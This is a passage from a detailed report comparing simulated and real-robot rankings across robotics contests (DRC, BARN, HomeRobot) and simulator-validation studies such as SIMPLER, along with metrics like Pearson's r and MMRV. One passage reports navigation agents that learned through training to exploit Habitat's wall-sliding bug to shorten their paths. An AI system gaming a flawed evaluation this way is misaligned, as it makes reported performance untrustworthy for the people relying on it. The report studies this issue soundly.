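A contest score can predict how well a team will do later even if it doesn't show that the team's code will work on a real robot. DARPA was choosing teams, so IHMC's 52 points were a good reason to give IHMC a robot, even though they gave little reason to expect its June software to run a real Atlas. IHMC did not try to qualify with that software.

Team skill is probably the main reason the DRC ranking held. When a developer tests a fixed policy in simulation and then deploys it, no team recalibrates the arm, rewrites the controller or swaps the hand for a hook in between. The developer's skill helps only to the extent that it is already in the program, for instance through training the policy to tolerate noisy sensors. The DRC therefore gives little support to the idea that simulated scores will rank fixed policies correctly on hardware.

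Many developers keep updating a policy after its simulated test, which makes them more like the DRC teams. A good score may then be a fair sign that the developer will eventually produce something that works, but it comes from an earlier version than the one in the robot.

### What would settle it

The most informative experiment could have been run in August 2013, when the robots arrived. Each team could have frozen its June software and had the same operators run it on the real Atlas under a safety line. If the teams had ranked in the same order as in simulation, the software would explain much of why the order held. If that order had returned only after four months of repairs, the explanation would be the teams themselves. Running the December software in Gazebo would also have tested whether programs that had improved on hardware scored better in simulation.

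Some teams had most of what a smaller version would need. IHMC could switch between two controllers while keeping the same robot, interface and operators. Scoring a few dozen attempts with each controller would have shown how much of IHMC's performance came from its own. MIT could command its own simulator and the real robot through the same interface, so matched runs would have needed little more than robot time and careful records.

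Running the same software with different crews would test the other half of the question. *Team ViGIR at the DRC* (Kohlbrecher 2015) notes that two other teams at the Finals, Hector and VALOR, used ViGIR's software. But unlike ViGIR, neither team had an Atlas, so the robots differed as well as the crews.

Kohlbrecher lists public code from ViGIR, MIT and IHMC, although ViGIR held back its robot controller and communications software. If the version histories go back far enough, a researcher could measure how much of each team's code at the Trials predated the simulated contest. Line counts could mislead, because a few hundred lines of balance control can matter more than thousands of lines of menus.

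## Other competitions with a simulated and a physical stage

In other contests, simulated and physical rankings have matched less closely than in the DRC. In the BARN Challenge, a yearly contest in which small wheeled robots drive through tight obstacle courses, about seven in ten pairs of teams have finished in the same order in both stages. BARN teams, like the DRC teams, could adjust their software once they had the real robot. The 2023 HomeRobot challenge ran the same code in both stages. The program that came last in simulation did best on the physical robot, though each program had only three physical runs.

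### The Real Robot Challenge

The Real Robot Challenge used the TriFinger, a platform with three robotic fingers that push, lift and turn a small object. Teams in the 2020 and 2021 contests first had to do well in a simulator (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, *Real Robot Challenge*, 2021). Those that qualified could send code over the internet to real TriFingers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, where it ran without supervision.

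In 2020 the robot had to move a 65 mm cube to a target position and, at the hardest of four levels, also turn it to a target orientation. A run lasted two minutes, and the software measured the error 1,000 times a second. The error in position was:

e = ½ × (horizontal distance / 0.39 m + height difference / 0.1 m)

A run's score was the negative of the sum of its 120,000 errors, so a perfect score would be zero. The organisers averaged the scores from several runs at each level, multiplied the four averages by 1, 2, 3 and 4 so that harder levels counted more, and added the results.

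The second phase repeated the simulated task on the real robots, with the same set of targets for every team. This would have allowed an excellent check of the simulated ranking, but Bauer and colleagues give scores only for the physical phases. We can conclude only that teams that passed the simulated test still performed very differently on the real robots. Seven teams qualified with what the organisers call excellent performance, yet the six with scores for the second phase ranged from about −124,000 to −488,000.

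The qualified teams could also change their code. Before the last evaluation, they made thousands of submissions to the real robots, using about 250 hours of robot time.

The contest does show how well one physical test predicts another. In the third phase, the organisers replaced the cube with a narrow block measuring 20 by 20 by 80 mm, which is harder to grasp. Six teams have scores for both physical phases, and the rank correlation between them is 0.66. One team, code-named troubledhare, dropped from second to fifth, while the other five kept the same order relative to one another. A simulator whose rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with physical rankings would therefore predict them as well as a physical test with a different object did here.

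In 2021 six teams qualified in simulation, but only four submitted a solution for the first physical stage, in which the robot carried the cube through a series of targets. No team solved the second physical stage, which required arranging 25 dice in a pattern.

### BARN's five contests

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) contest has taken place every year since 2022 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. Its organisers, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), described the first contest in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* and kept that title for their later reports.

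Every team programs the same robot, a Clearpath Jackal with a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The qualifier takes place in Gazebo, the simulator used for the VRC. Each team's software drives through 50 courses it has not seen before, ten times each. A run scores zero if the robot hits anything or fails to reach the goal. Otherwise the score is:

s = T<sub>opt</sub> / clip(T, 4T<sub>opt</sub>, 8T<sub>opt</sub>)

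Here *T* is the time the robot took and *T*<sub>opt</sub> is the time it would need to drive the shortest path at full speed. The clip function counts any time under 4*T*<sub>opt</sub> as 4*T*<sub>opt</sub>, and any time over 8*T*<sub>opt</sub> as 8*T*<sub>opt</sub>. A successful run therefore scored between 0.125 and 0.25. Several teams had almost reached the maximum, so from 2024 the organisers used 2*T*<sub>opt</sub> as the lower limit, which raised the maximum to 0.5.

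For the final, the organisers build three courses out of cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. Teams get five timed trials on each course. The best three from each course count, so the highest possible score is nine successes, and the organisers use average time to break ties.

The table lists only teams that competed in both stages.

| Year | Order in simulation | Order on hardware | Pairs in the same order |
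|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple, UT Austin, Virginia | UT Austin, Virginia, Temple | 1 of 3 |
| 2023 | KUL+FM, INVENTEC, Almería, UT Austin, Temple, Virginia | KUL+FM, INVENTEC, Almería, Virginia, UT Austin, Temple | 13 of 15 |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI, AIMS, EIT-NUS, MLDA_EEE | LiCS-KI, MLDA_EEE, AIMS, EIT-NUS | 4 of 6 |
| 2025 | RobotiXX, EW-Glab, RRSL, Virginia | RRSL, RobotiXX, Virginia, EW-Glab | 3 of 6 |
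| 2026 | IN2BOT, EW-Glab, UFAM + INDT, Team Robo | IN2BOT, EW-Glab, Team Robo, UFAM + INDT | 5 of 6 |

Across the five years, 26 of 36 pairs of teams (72 per cent) ranked in the same order in the simulated and physical stages. If simulated and physical performance were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur about 2 per cent of the time. That figure treats the years as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some teams entered more than once.

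Much of the evidence comes from 2023, the only year with enough teams for a rank correlation. The correlation was 0.83, and 21 of the 720 possible orders of six teams would match the simulated order at least as well. In the other four years combined, 13 of 21 pairs of teams finished in the same order in both stages. At least that many would do so by chance almost a quarter of the time. In the DRC, 18 of 21 pairs kept their simulated order at the Trials.

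The best simulated team among those present won the final in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In 2022 it came last.

Some of the disagreement comes from the physical stage, where a handful of trials decides the result. In two of the ten reversed pairs, the teams had the same number of successes and differed only in average time. In one of these pairs, AIMS and MLDA_EEE in 2024, AIMS was slower on average partly because three of its successes were on the longest course, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 report.

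Luck can also keep the physical ranking the same as the simulated one. In 2026 the robots' wireless links suffered interference, which the organisers attribute mainly to a robot racing event nearby. According to Xiao and colleagues' report on the 2026 contest, EW-Glab had no connection to its robot for most of its session on the third course, while IN2BOT had no interruptions. Before that course, EW-Glab led IN2BOT by five successes to four. EW-Glab then scored none and IN2BOT scored three, so the two finished in the same order as in simulation. Two successes on the third course would have tied EW-Glab with IN2BOT, and EW-Glab had been the faster team.

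Simulated scores were a poor guide to how often robots succeeded on the physical courses. IN2BOT earned 0.4975 out of a possible 0.5 in the simulator, so it almost never failed there. On the physical courses it succeeded in 7 of 18 attempts, including three for which teams could not tune their software beforehand. The official result of 7 of 9 is higher because it leaves out most of the failures.

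### Tuning between the stages

The BARN organisers meant to run the same software in both stages. In 2022 they tried this with the three finalists, but none of the submitted systems finished a physical trial without a collision. They then changed the rules to give each team 30 minutes to adjust its software before each course.

That change favoured software that people could adjust quickly. UT Austin used conventional planning methods with many settings. The team spent the first 20 minutes of each timed session looking for settings that worked, then completed three cautious trials before trying to go faster. Temple had won in simulation with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The team had trained the network on a smaller robot in a simulated lobby with moving pedestrians, and retraining it at the conference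 was impractical. Most of its collisions were light grazes along the side, which fits a program that had learned to steer a narrower robot.

Temple returned in 2023 with a lower simulated score because, according to Xiao and colleagues' 2023 report, it had concentrated on making its software work on the real robot. The team could not travel to London, so the organisers ran the system it had submitted for the simulated stage, which failed all 15 trials. The five teams that attended all tuned their systems on site, and each succeeded at least three times. For those five, the rank correlation between simulated and physical results is 0.90.

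Teams reworked their software between the simulated and physical stages in 2023 and 2024, so the similar rankings in the two stages are weaker evidence that the sim-to-real gap had shrunk than the organisers suggested. INVENTEC, which came second in both stages in 2023, used one method to check for obstacles ahead in simulation and another on the robot. In 2024, EIT-NUS scored 0.3795 in simulation and then failed all 15 physical trials.

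Learned software did sometimes keep its rank, however. LiCS-KI won both stages in 2024 with a neural network trained to imitate the previous year's winning program, KUL+FM. The team added random noise to the demonstrations to train it on a wider range of situations. For the real robot, the team also added a separate layer of software that checked for imminent collisions and a mapping program that helped the robot locate itself. The network evidently transferred well, but the added software helped, and it was not used in the simulated stage.

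In 2025 the organisers again tried to discourage tuning. On the first course, each team had five minutes to set up, without access to the course, and then ran five trials in a row. This was a fairer test of software meant for a real robot than the attempt in 2022, though teams could have changed their code since the qualifier. The results went against the simulated ranking:

| Team | Simulated score (of 0.5) | Untuned successes on the first course (of 5) |
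|---|---|---|
| RobotiXX | 0.4873 | 0 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4736 | 0 |
| RRSL | 0.3558 | 5 |
| Virginia | 0.3475 | 0 |

RRSL's controller used fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with graded categories such as "near" and "far". The rules that year allowed a robot to touch boxes without moving them, and RRSL's did so in two of the five trials. In their report on the 2025 contest, Xiao and colleagues say that none of the other three teams could finish a trial without a harder collision. Teams could tune again for the remaining courses, and any team that succeeded in a first, untuned attempt earned a bonus. Only one of the 12 such attempts in 2026 succeeded.

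These results support the view that simulated rankings predicted physical rankings in the DRC more because of the teams than because of their programs. BARN teams had minutes to adapt, compared with months for DRC teams, and their simulated ranking predicted the physical one less well. With no tuning at all, most systems failed, so there was little basis for ranking them.

### HomeRobot and frozen code

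The HomeRobot challenge is the only contest considered here that tested frozen code throughout. A robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and move it from one kind of furniture to another, such as a cup from a couch to a chair. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Teams submitted their software as a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers tested each image on 250 episodes in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. They then ran the same images from the top three teams on a real Stretch robot, a wheeled base with a single arm, in an apartment none of the teams had seen. They also ran two baseline programs of their own, one with hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning.

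| Program | Full success, simulated | Full success, real | Partial success, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0.0% | 66.6% |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Baseline, hand-written rules | 0.8% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Baseline, reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 66.6% | 86.7% |

Yenamandra and colleagues conclude that simulation was predictive because UniTeam, the simulated winner, had a successful physical run. That is fair for the three teams, which ranked in the same order in both stages (though only partial success separated Rulai and KuzHum), but not for all five programs. The program that never succeeded in 250 simulated episodes succeeded in two of its three physical runs, more than any other. Across the five programs, the rank correlation between simulated and physical full success is −0.53.

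Three runs are far too few to make that number reliable. A program with a one-in-three chance of success on each run will fail all three 30 per cent of the time and succeed at least twice 26 per cent of the time. Before the contest, Yenamandra and Ramachandran (2023) introduced the benchmark and reported a real-world success rate of 20 per cent for their baselines. At that rate, a program would succeed in at least two of three runs about 10 per cent of the time, so the surprising result could easily be luck.

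Ranking the real runs by partial success gives yet another result, a correlation of +0.30 with simulated full success. Partial success is supposed to be the share of four steps completed: finding the object, grasping it, finding the destination and placing the object there. But the scores are doubtful, because UniTeam's is 100 per cent, which should mean it completed every step of every run, and it completed only a third of its runs. AI Habitat's *NeurIPS 2023 HomeRobot*, the official results page, lists UniTeam's real success rate as 0.5, which three pass-or-fail runs can't produce.

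The difference in success rates is better established. Zero successes in 250 simulated episodes suggests a true rate of at most about 1 per cent, far below the baselines' 20 per cent in the earlier hardware tests. The simulated task seems to have been much harder than the real one. It used many objects and rooms, while the physical stage used a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon in three arrangements of one apartment. The organisers also relaxed the rule that a run ends at the first collision. Real robots bumped into furniture so often that the organisers let them continue until the third.

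Physical success rates can therefore be higher or lower than simulated ones. A developer who rejected every program with a simulated success rate below 5 per cent would have discarded both baselines, which produced three of the four successful physical runs in the contest.

### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, is much less useful for this comparison. Teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and other underground spaces for objects. DARPA ran virtual and physical competitions in parallel. The virtual competition was not a qualifier, and most teams entered only one of the two.

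CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team led from Prague, was an exception. It finished second in the virtual final and sixth of eight in the physical one. These results are weak evidence about simulation because the opponents and conditions differed. Physical teams brought their own robots and had a human supervisor, while software in the virtual competition had to work without human help.

### Entrants who missed the physical stage

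Like the VRC, these qualifiers don't show how most eliminated entrants would have done on hardware, but HomeRobot and BARN provide a few hardware results for entrants below the cutoff.

The two HomeRobot baselines are the clearest case. Seven teams beat both of them in simulation, so they would not have qualified, and the organisers tested them on the real robot only for comparison. Rulai and KuzHum did qualify but had no full successes on the real robot.

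RRSL came seventh of nine in BARN's 2025 simulated qualifier but won the physical stage with seven successes, against three for the runner-up, RobotiXX. The organisers invited eight teams that year, but only four the year before. With four places, RRSL would not have been invited, and the contest's records would not have shown that the qualifier had excluded the team that would have won.

Other teams drop out because of travel or setup problems. FSMT, an individual who won the 2025 qualifier, did not compete in Atlanta, and neither did three of the other seven invited teams. In 2026 KKato, third in simulation, withdrew because it could not get its software running on the real robot. The count of 36 pairs excludes KKato, although a simulated test should predict this kind of failure. If KKato counts as tied for last with UFAM + INDT, which had no successes, the rank correlation for 2026 is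 0.67 across five teams.

When teams like these are missing, a qualifier can look more predictive than it is, whereas range restriction usually makes it look less predictive. Organisers could cheaply measure which effect is larger by sending one or two randomly chosen entrants from below the cut to the physical stage.

| Contest | Entrants with both results | Was the code frozen? | Agreement between simulation and hardware |
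|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, VRC and Finals | 7 | No, two years of changes | Rank correlation 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Real Robot Challenge, 2020 and 2021 | None with published simulated scores | No | Unknown |
| BARN 2022 | 3 | No, 30 minutes of tuning per course | 1 of 3 pairs |
| BARN 2023 | 6 | No, except for Temple | Rank correlation 0.83 |
| BARN 2024 | 4 | No | 4 of 6 pairs |
| BARN 2025 | 4 | No, but no tuning on the first course | 3 of 6 pairs |
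| BARN 2026 | 4 | No | 5 of 6 pairs |
| HomeRobot 2023 | 5, including two baselines | Yes | Rank correlation −0.53 for full success, +0.30 for partial success |
| Subterranean Challenge | Too few | No, separate competitions | Not comparable |

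## How simulators are now checked against real robots

Robotics researchers now often check a simulator by paired evaluation, testing the same policies on matched tasks in simulation and on hardware. HomeRobot did something similar with its contest entries, but in a paired evaluation the researchers choose the policies, and they are testing the simulator. Nobody repairs the code between the two tests, so agreement between the results can't come from a team's skill at fixing problems, as much of it probably did in the DRC. The agreement does depend heavily on which policies the researchers include and how they summarise the comparison.

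### The four steps

1. The researchers choose policies that range from poor to good, since equally good policies would have no order for the simulator to reproduce. A cheap way to get a range is to add copies of a policy saved partway through training, as in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026).
2. They copy the real scene into the simulator, by scanning a room or by modelling the robot, the objects and the camera. The team behind *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) instead gave a video-generating model the first images from a robot's four cameras and had it predict what the cameras would show next.
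3. They run matched trials, with the same starting positions, instructions and definition of success in both places.
4. They compare each policy's simulated success rate with its real one.

Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, so researchers run more of them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks under several kinds of disturbance, with 20 simulated trials for every five real ones.

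Even a good simulator can disagree with the robot on a single trial, because a grasp that barely succeeds in simulation may fail on the real robot, or the reverse. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses this problem by averaging the results of 20 simulated trials for each real one, started from different positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting point.

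### Kadian's scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran an early paired evaluation of indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, they tested whether results from the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a simulation-only contest, would hold on a robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each in about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator.

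The study tested nine navigation agents trained in simulation with different sensors and training conditions. Each agent drove five routes in each of three layouts, with three runs per route in the Habitat simulator and three on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The physical runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute. A run succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 cm of its goal.

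Kadian and colleagues defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient as Pearson's correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. With the contest's settings, the coefficient for success rate was only 0.18. Almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

The main fault they found was in how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, instead of stopping. The agents had learned by trial and error to use this to shorten their paths. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around an obstacle could be counted as a straight path through it. On the real robot, bump sensors stopped the wheels on contact, so sliding failed. Some DRC teams had exploited a similar flaw in Gazebo, but people had discovered that one,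 while the agents in Habitat found theirs through ordinary training.

The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off at each of 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a second score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five out of 36. The contest settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

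### How SIMPLER matched control and appearance

Manipulation is harder to simulate than navigation because the robot changes the scene by touching it. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argued that a simulator doesn't need to replicate reality exactly if policies rank in the same order in simulation as on real robots. Their simulator, SIMPLER, covers two common robot arms and tests policies other researchers had trained on real data. They focused on two differences between simulation and reality.

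The first was control. The same command should move the simulated arm as it moves the real one, but when they copied the real controller's settings into the simulator, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up. They replayed commands from existing datasets of real robot recordings in the simulator and measured how far the simulated hand strayed from the recorded path in position and angle. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimize this error.

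The second was appearance, since these policies choose their movements from camera images. Li and colleagues took a photograph of the real scene, erased the robot and the movable objects, and used the edited photograph as the background for the simulation. They also copied real textures onto the simulated objects and matched the simulated arm's colour to the real one. The policy Octo-Base never picked up the can with the original simulated arm but succeeded in 29 per cent of trials with one of the recoloured arms.

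The researchers tested this sensitivity to colour on the real robot by wrapping its arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 per cent to zero, while RT-1-X, which had been less sensitive in simulation, fell only from 76 to 52 per cent. This successful prediction is better evidence for the simulator than a correlation with results the researchers already had, although it covers only two policies and one task.

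### Pearson's r and MMRV

If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the simulated score of policy *i*, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, Pearson's correlation is:

r = Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √(Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² × Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²)

Li and colleagues objected to using *r* alone for two reasons. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be low even when a simulator ranks every policy correctly, if the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved. It is also unstable when the policies have similar real scores, because a few lucky trials can change it a lot. Spearman's rank correlation avoids the first problem, but it counts a swap between two nearly equal policies the same as a swap between a good one and a bad one.

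They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, one looks at all the others that the simulator put on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference in real score. MMRV is the average of these differences over all *N* policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> V(i, j)

Here V(i, j) = |y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>| if *i* and *j* rank in different orders in simulation and in reality, and 0 otherwise. The MMRV is 0 when the two rankings match.

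SIMPLER had an average *r* of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056 across six policies and three groups of tasks. Matching the controls helped. On the can task, MMRV was 0.031 with the fitted joint settings but 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate sets. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, matching appearance helped only when the researchers matched everything. MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.050 with full matching, and 0.142 when they matched the background and the drawers but not the arm.

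The can's physical properties mattered much less. Li and colleagues varied its mass from 10 to 80 grams and the grip's friction by a factor of eight, and MMRV stayed at 0.031. This may not hold for tasks where force matters more, such as the drilling that overheated the Atlas forearms.

Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are too high or too low. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated score minus real score. The table applies all three measures to the two invented examples used earlier to distinguish order from level.

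| Simulated scores | Real scores | r | MMRV | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50 per cent | 40, 25, 5 per cent | 0.997 | 0 | +47 points |
| 60, 50, 40 per cent | 40, 50, 60 per cent | −1 | 17 points | 0 |

A high *r* can also hide errors in the best policies' scores. *PrimeSim* (2026) includes a test of a video-generating model on eight policies, with a conventional simulator used in place of the real world. The correlation was 0.91, but the model scored the three strongest policies 12 to 18 points too low, compared with an average error of about 8 points.

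Pooling several tasks into one correlation can also hide errors in how a simulator ranks policies within each task. Suppose two policies succeed on a real robot 90 and 80 per cent of the time on an easy task, and 20 and 10 per cent on a hard one. A simulator gives them 80 and 90 on the easy task and 10 and 20 on the hard one. It ranks the wrong policy first on both tasks, but *r* over the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation, as they do on the robot. Viola (2026) warns about this effect in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task for its correlations, but calculates MMRV within each task, which avoids the problem.

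MMRV within tasks can be perfect even when a simulator ranks the policies wrongly on average, which matters to anyone who needs one policy for every task. In an example of Viola's, policy A succeeds in reality 60 per cent of the time on the first task and never on the second, while policy B never succeeds on the first and succeeds half the time on the second. A is better on average, by 30 per cent to 25. In simulation, A succeeds 10 per cent of the time on the first task and B 90 per cent of the time on the second, with zeros elsewhere. The simulator ranks the policies correctly on each task, so MMRV is 0, but B's simulated average is 45 per cent and A's is 5.

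MMRV also depends on how far apart the real scores are. If all the policies' real success rates are within five percentage points of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks them in exactly the reverse order. A low value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of real scores.

### MMRV for the DRC Trials

The same calculation works for the DRC, with teams in place of policies. If HKU's simulated score is 23, two pairs of teams finished in the opposite order at the Trials from the simulated contest. WPI and MIT were 5 points apart at the Trials, and ViGIR and TROOPER were 1 point apart. WPI and TRACLabs tied at the Trials, so that pair doesn't count as misordered. If HKU's simulated score is 25, HKU also ranks above TROOPER in simulation, although TROOPER beat it by 6 points at the Trials.

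| Team | Largest gap, HKU at 23 | Largest gap, HKU at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 0 | 0 |
| WPI | 5 | 5 |
| MIT | 5 | 5 |
| TRACLabs | 0 | 0 |
| ViGIR | 1 | 1 |
| TROOPER | 1 | 6 |
| HKU | 0 | 6 |
| Average (MMRV) | 12/7 = 1.7 points | 23/7 = 3.3 points |

As fractions of the 32 possible points, these averages are 0.054 and 0.103. A simulated contest that ranked the seven teams in exactly the reverse order would have had an MMRV of 12.6 points, or 0.39. The simulated ranking was much better than this worst possible one, whichever score HKU gets.

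The choice of score for HKU nearly doubles MMRV but lowers the rank correlation only from 0.90 to 0.83, because HKU did so badly at the Trials. Ranking it above TROOPER swaps two adjacent teams in the simulated order, but of the three ranking errors, this one involves the largest gap in real points.

The lower MMRV is almost the same as SIMPLER's average of 0.056, but this doesn't show that the two simulators are equally good. SIMPLER's average is based on the success rates of fixed policies, whereas the lower MMRV is based on contest points earned by teams that had six months to change their software.

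Viola proves that the policy with the highest simulated score can fall short of the policy that is really best by at most *N*/2 times the MMRV. For the seven DRC teams, that limit is 6 points with HKU at 23 and 11.5 with HKU at 25. The actual shortfall was zero, because IHMC came first both times.

### Tuning and testing on the same policies

Kadian and colleagues used the same nine agents to choose the simulator's settings and to report how well it predicted reality. A correlation based on nine agents varies considerably by chance, so the best result from 22 settings is probably partly due to chance. The correlation of 0.844 therefore probably overstates how well the tuned simulator would predict reality with new agents or in another room.

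Most of the improvement was probably real, however. The tuning changed only one thing, and the researchers had an independent reason to change it, since the real robot does not slide along walls. They also published each agent's score for short, successful paths, which allows a partial check. The correlation is still higher without sliding, no matter which one of the nine agents is left out.

The size of the improvement is less certain because it depends heavily on one of the nine agents. That agent, which estimated distances from ordinary colour images, did much worse in simulation than on the robot, with or without sliding. When it is excluded, turning off sliding raises the correlation from 0.79 to 0.91, less than half the gain reported for all nine agents.

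Setting movement error to zero is harder to justify physically, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may have been wrong. When a setting improves the correlation but makes the simulator less realistic, the improvement might not hold for other agents.

The usual remedy is to tune the simulator on some policies and test it on others. *CausalSim* (2022) did this with a simulator for video streaming. It excluded the streaming algorithm under test from the data used to build and tune the simulator, and tuned the simulator by having it predict each remaining algorithm's behaviour from data on the others. Across 33 versions of the simulator, the error in these predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the error for the excluded algorithm. In robotics, a laboratory may have time to test only nine policies, so holding some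 back leaves few for tuning.

SIMPLER mostly avoids this problem because Li and colleagues fitted the joint settings to recorded movements instead of policy scores. But they also compared two ways of handling appearance, copying the real scene and averaging over many random variations of it, and recommended copying after it did better on their six policies. The published scores may therefore make SIMPLER look slightly more accurate than it is.

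Some researchers adjust the policies to the simulator as well. *PolaRiS* (2025) trained every policy briefly on simulated data before testing it in simulation. This can help a policy handle unfamiliar-looking images, but the policy scored in simulation is then slightly different from the original. In *A Practical Recipe*, training on ten simulated demonstrations per task improved the match with reality, but training on 20 made the policies' weaknesses look less realistic than no extra training did.

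### Very weak policies

In almost any simulator, a working policy will score higher than a barely trained one. Including a few barely trained policies therefore raises *r* without showing that the simulator can rank good policies correctly.

In SIMPLER's can task, for example, four of the six policies succeeded on the real robot between 76 and 92 per cent of the time, while the other two managed 29 and 13 per cent. Li and colleagues report a correlation (*r*) of 0.976 between simulated and real success rates for all six. The same published scores give an *r* of only 0.62 for the four strong policies. Of those four, the policy that scored highest in simulation was third best on the real robot.

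MMRV also worsens without the two weak policies, from 0.031 with six policies to 0.047 with four. The simulator ranked both weak policies correctly, so each adds a zero to the average. MMRV is still less sensitive than *r* to the inclusion of weak policies.

Each policy had 75 real attempts at the can, and the best and third best differed by only five successes, which could easily be chance. The published results include too few trials to show how well SIMPLER ranks policies this close together, so the lower correlation doesn't prove that it is bad at ranking strong policies.

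On the drawer tasks, the weakest policy was so erratic that the robot's operators stopped testing it after two trials for fear of damage. The comparison included it with a real success rate of zero, although no developer would need a simulator to reject it.

The DRC's correlation also depends on the teams at the extremes. Without IHMC and HKU, *r* between the simulated contest and the Trials drops from 0.85 to 0.56. But DARPA needed to tell such teams apart. A range of quality inflates the correlation only if it is wider than the range the user will choose from.

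Viola's reanalysis of SIMPLER shows that the risk of choosing a policy by its simulated score depends on which policies are compared. Choosing the highest scorer of all six policies for each task would give a real success rate averaging 1.7 percentage points below that of the best policy. If only two policies were available for each task, and they were the pair for which the simulated results were most misleading, the loss would be 14.2 points. A developer deciding between two late versions of the same policy should therefore look for a simulator check that compared similarly good policies and included enough real trials to tell them apart.

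## How well simulators rank robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of simulated and real results have found anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none. For picking up objects, one simulator's ranking of policies almost exactly matched the ranking from real robots, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For a broader mix of tasks, another benchmark's simulated and real rankings had a correlation of 0.58, which fell to 0.18 when an automatic judge scored the robots' progress. Much of this spread comes from the choice of policies, tasks and scoring, so none of these figures measures the simulator alone.

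Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Two from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5, appear in most of the comparisons.

### From 0.98 to 0.18

The highest figure comes from Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. In the picking test, a robot arm grasps a named object and lifts it by at least a centimetre. Kim and colleagues took the real results from the 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a crowd-sourced testing project spread over many sites, and did not run matching trials on real robots themselves. Pearson's correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.96, and Spearman's rank correlation was 0.98. Ranking eight or nine policies correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours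 would give a rank correlation of 0.98. Simulated and real scores also correlated positively for opening and closing drawers, cabinets and other fixtures, but those results had fewer real episodes and wider error bars.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement. It tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and ten of them on 18 real tasks. Each of the ten had 180 real trials. Three people scored every trial from 0 to 100 for partial progress, without knowing which policy they were watching.

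| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 | 1 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 7.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 3 | 4 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4 | 8 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 | 9.0 | 5 | 3 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 7 | 6 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 8 | 2 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 9 | 10 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 10 | 9 |

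The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated here from the published results, is 0.58. Of the 45 pairs of policies, 31 (69 per cent) ranked in the same order in both sets, close to the 72 per cent for teams in the BARN contests. Six of the 14 reversed pairs involve InternVLA-A1.

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analysed RoboDojo's videos with a neural network that estimates how much of a task the robot has completed at each moment. It compared nine of the ten policies and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure.

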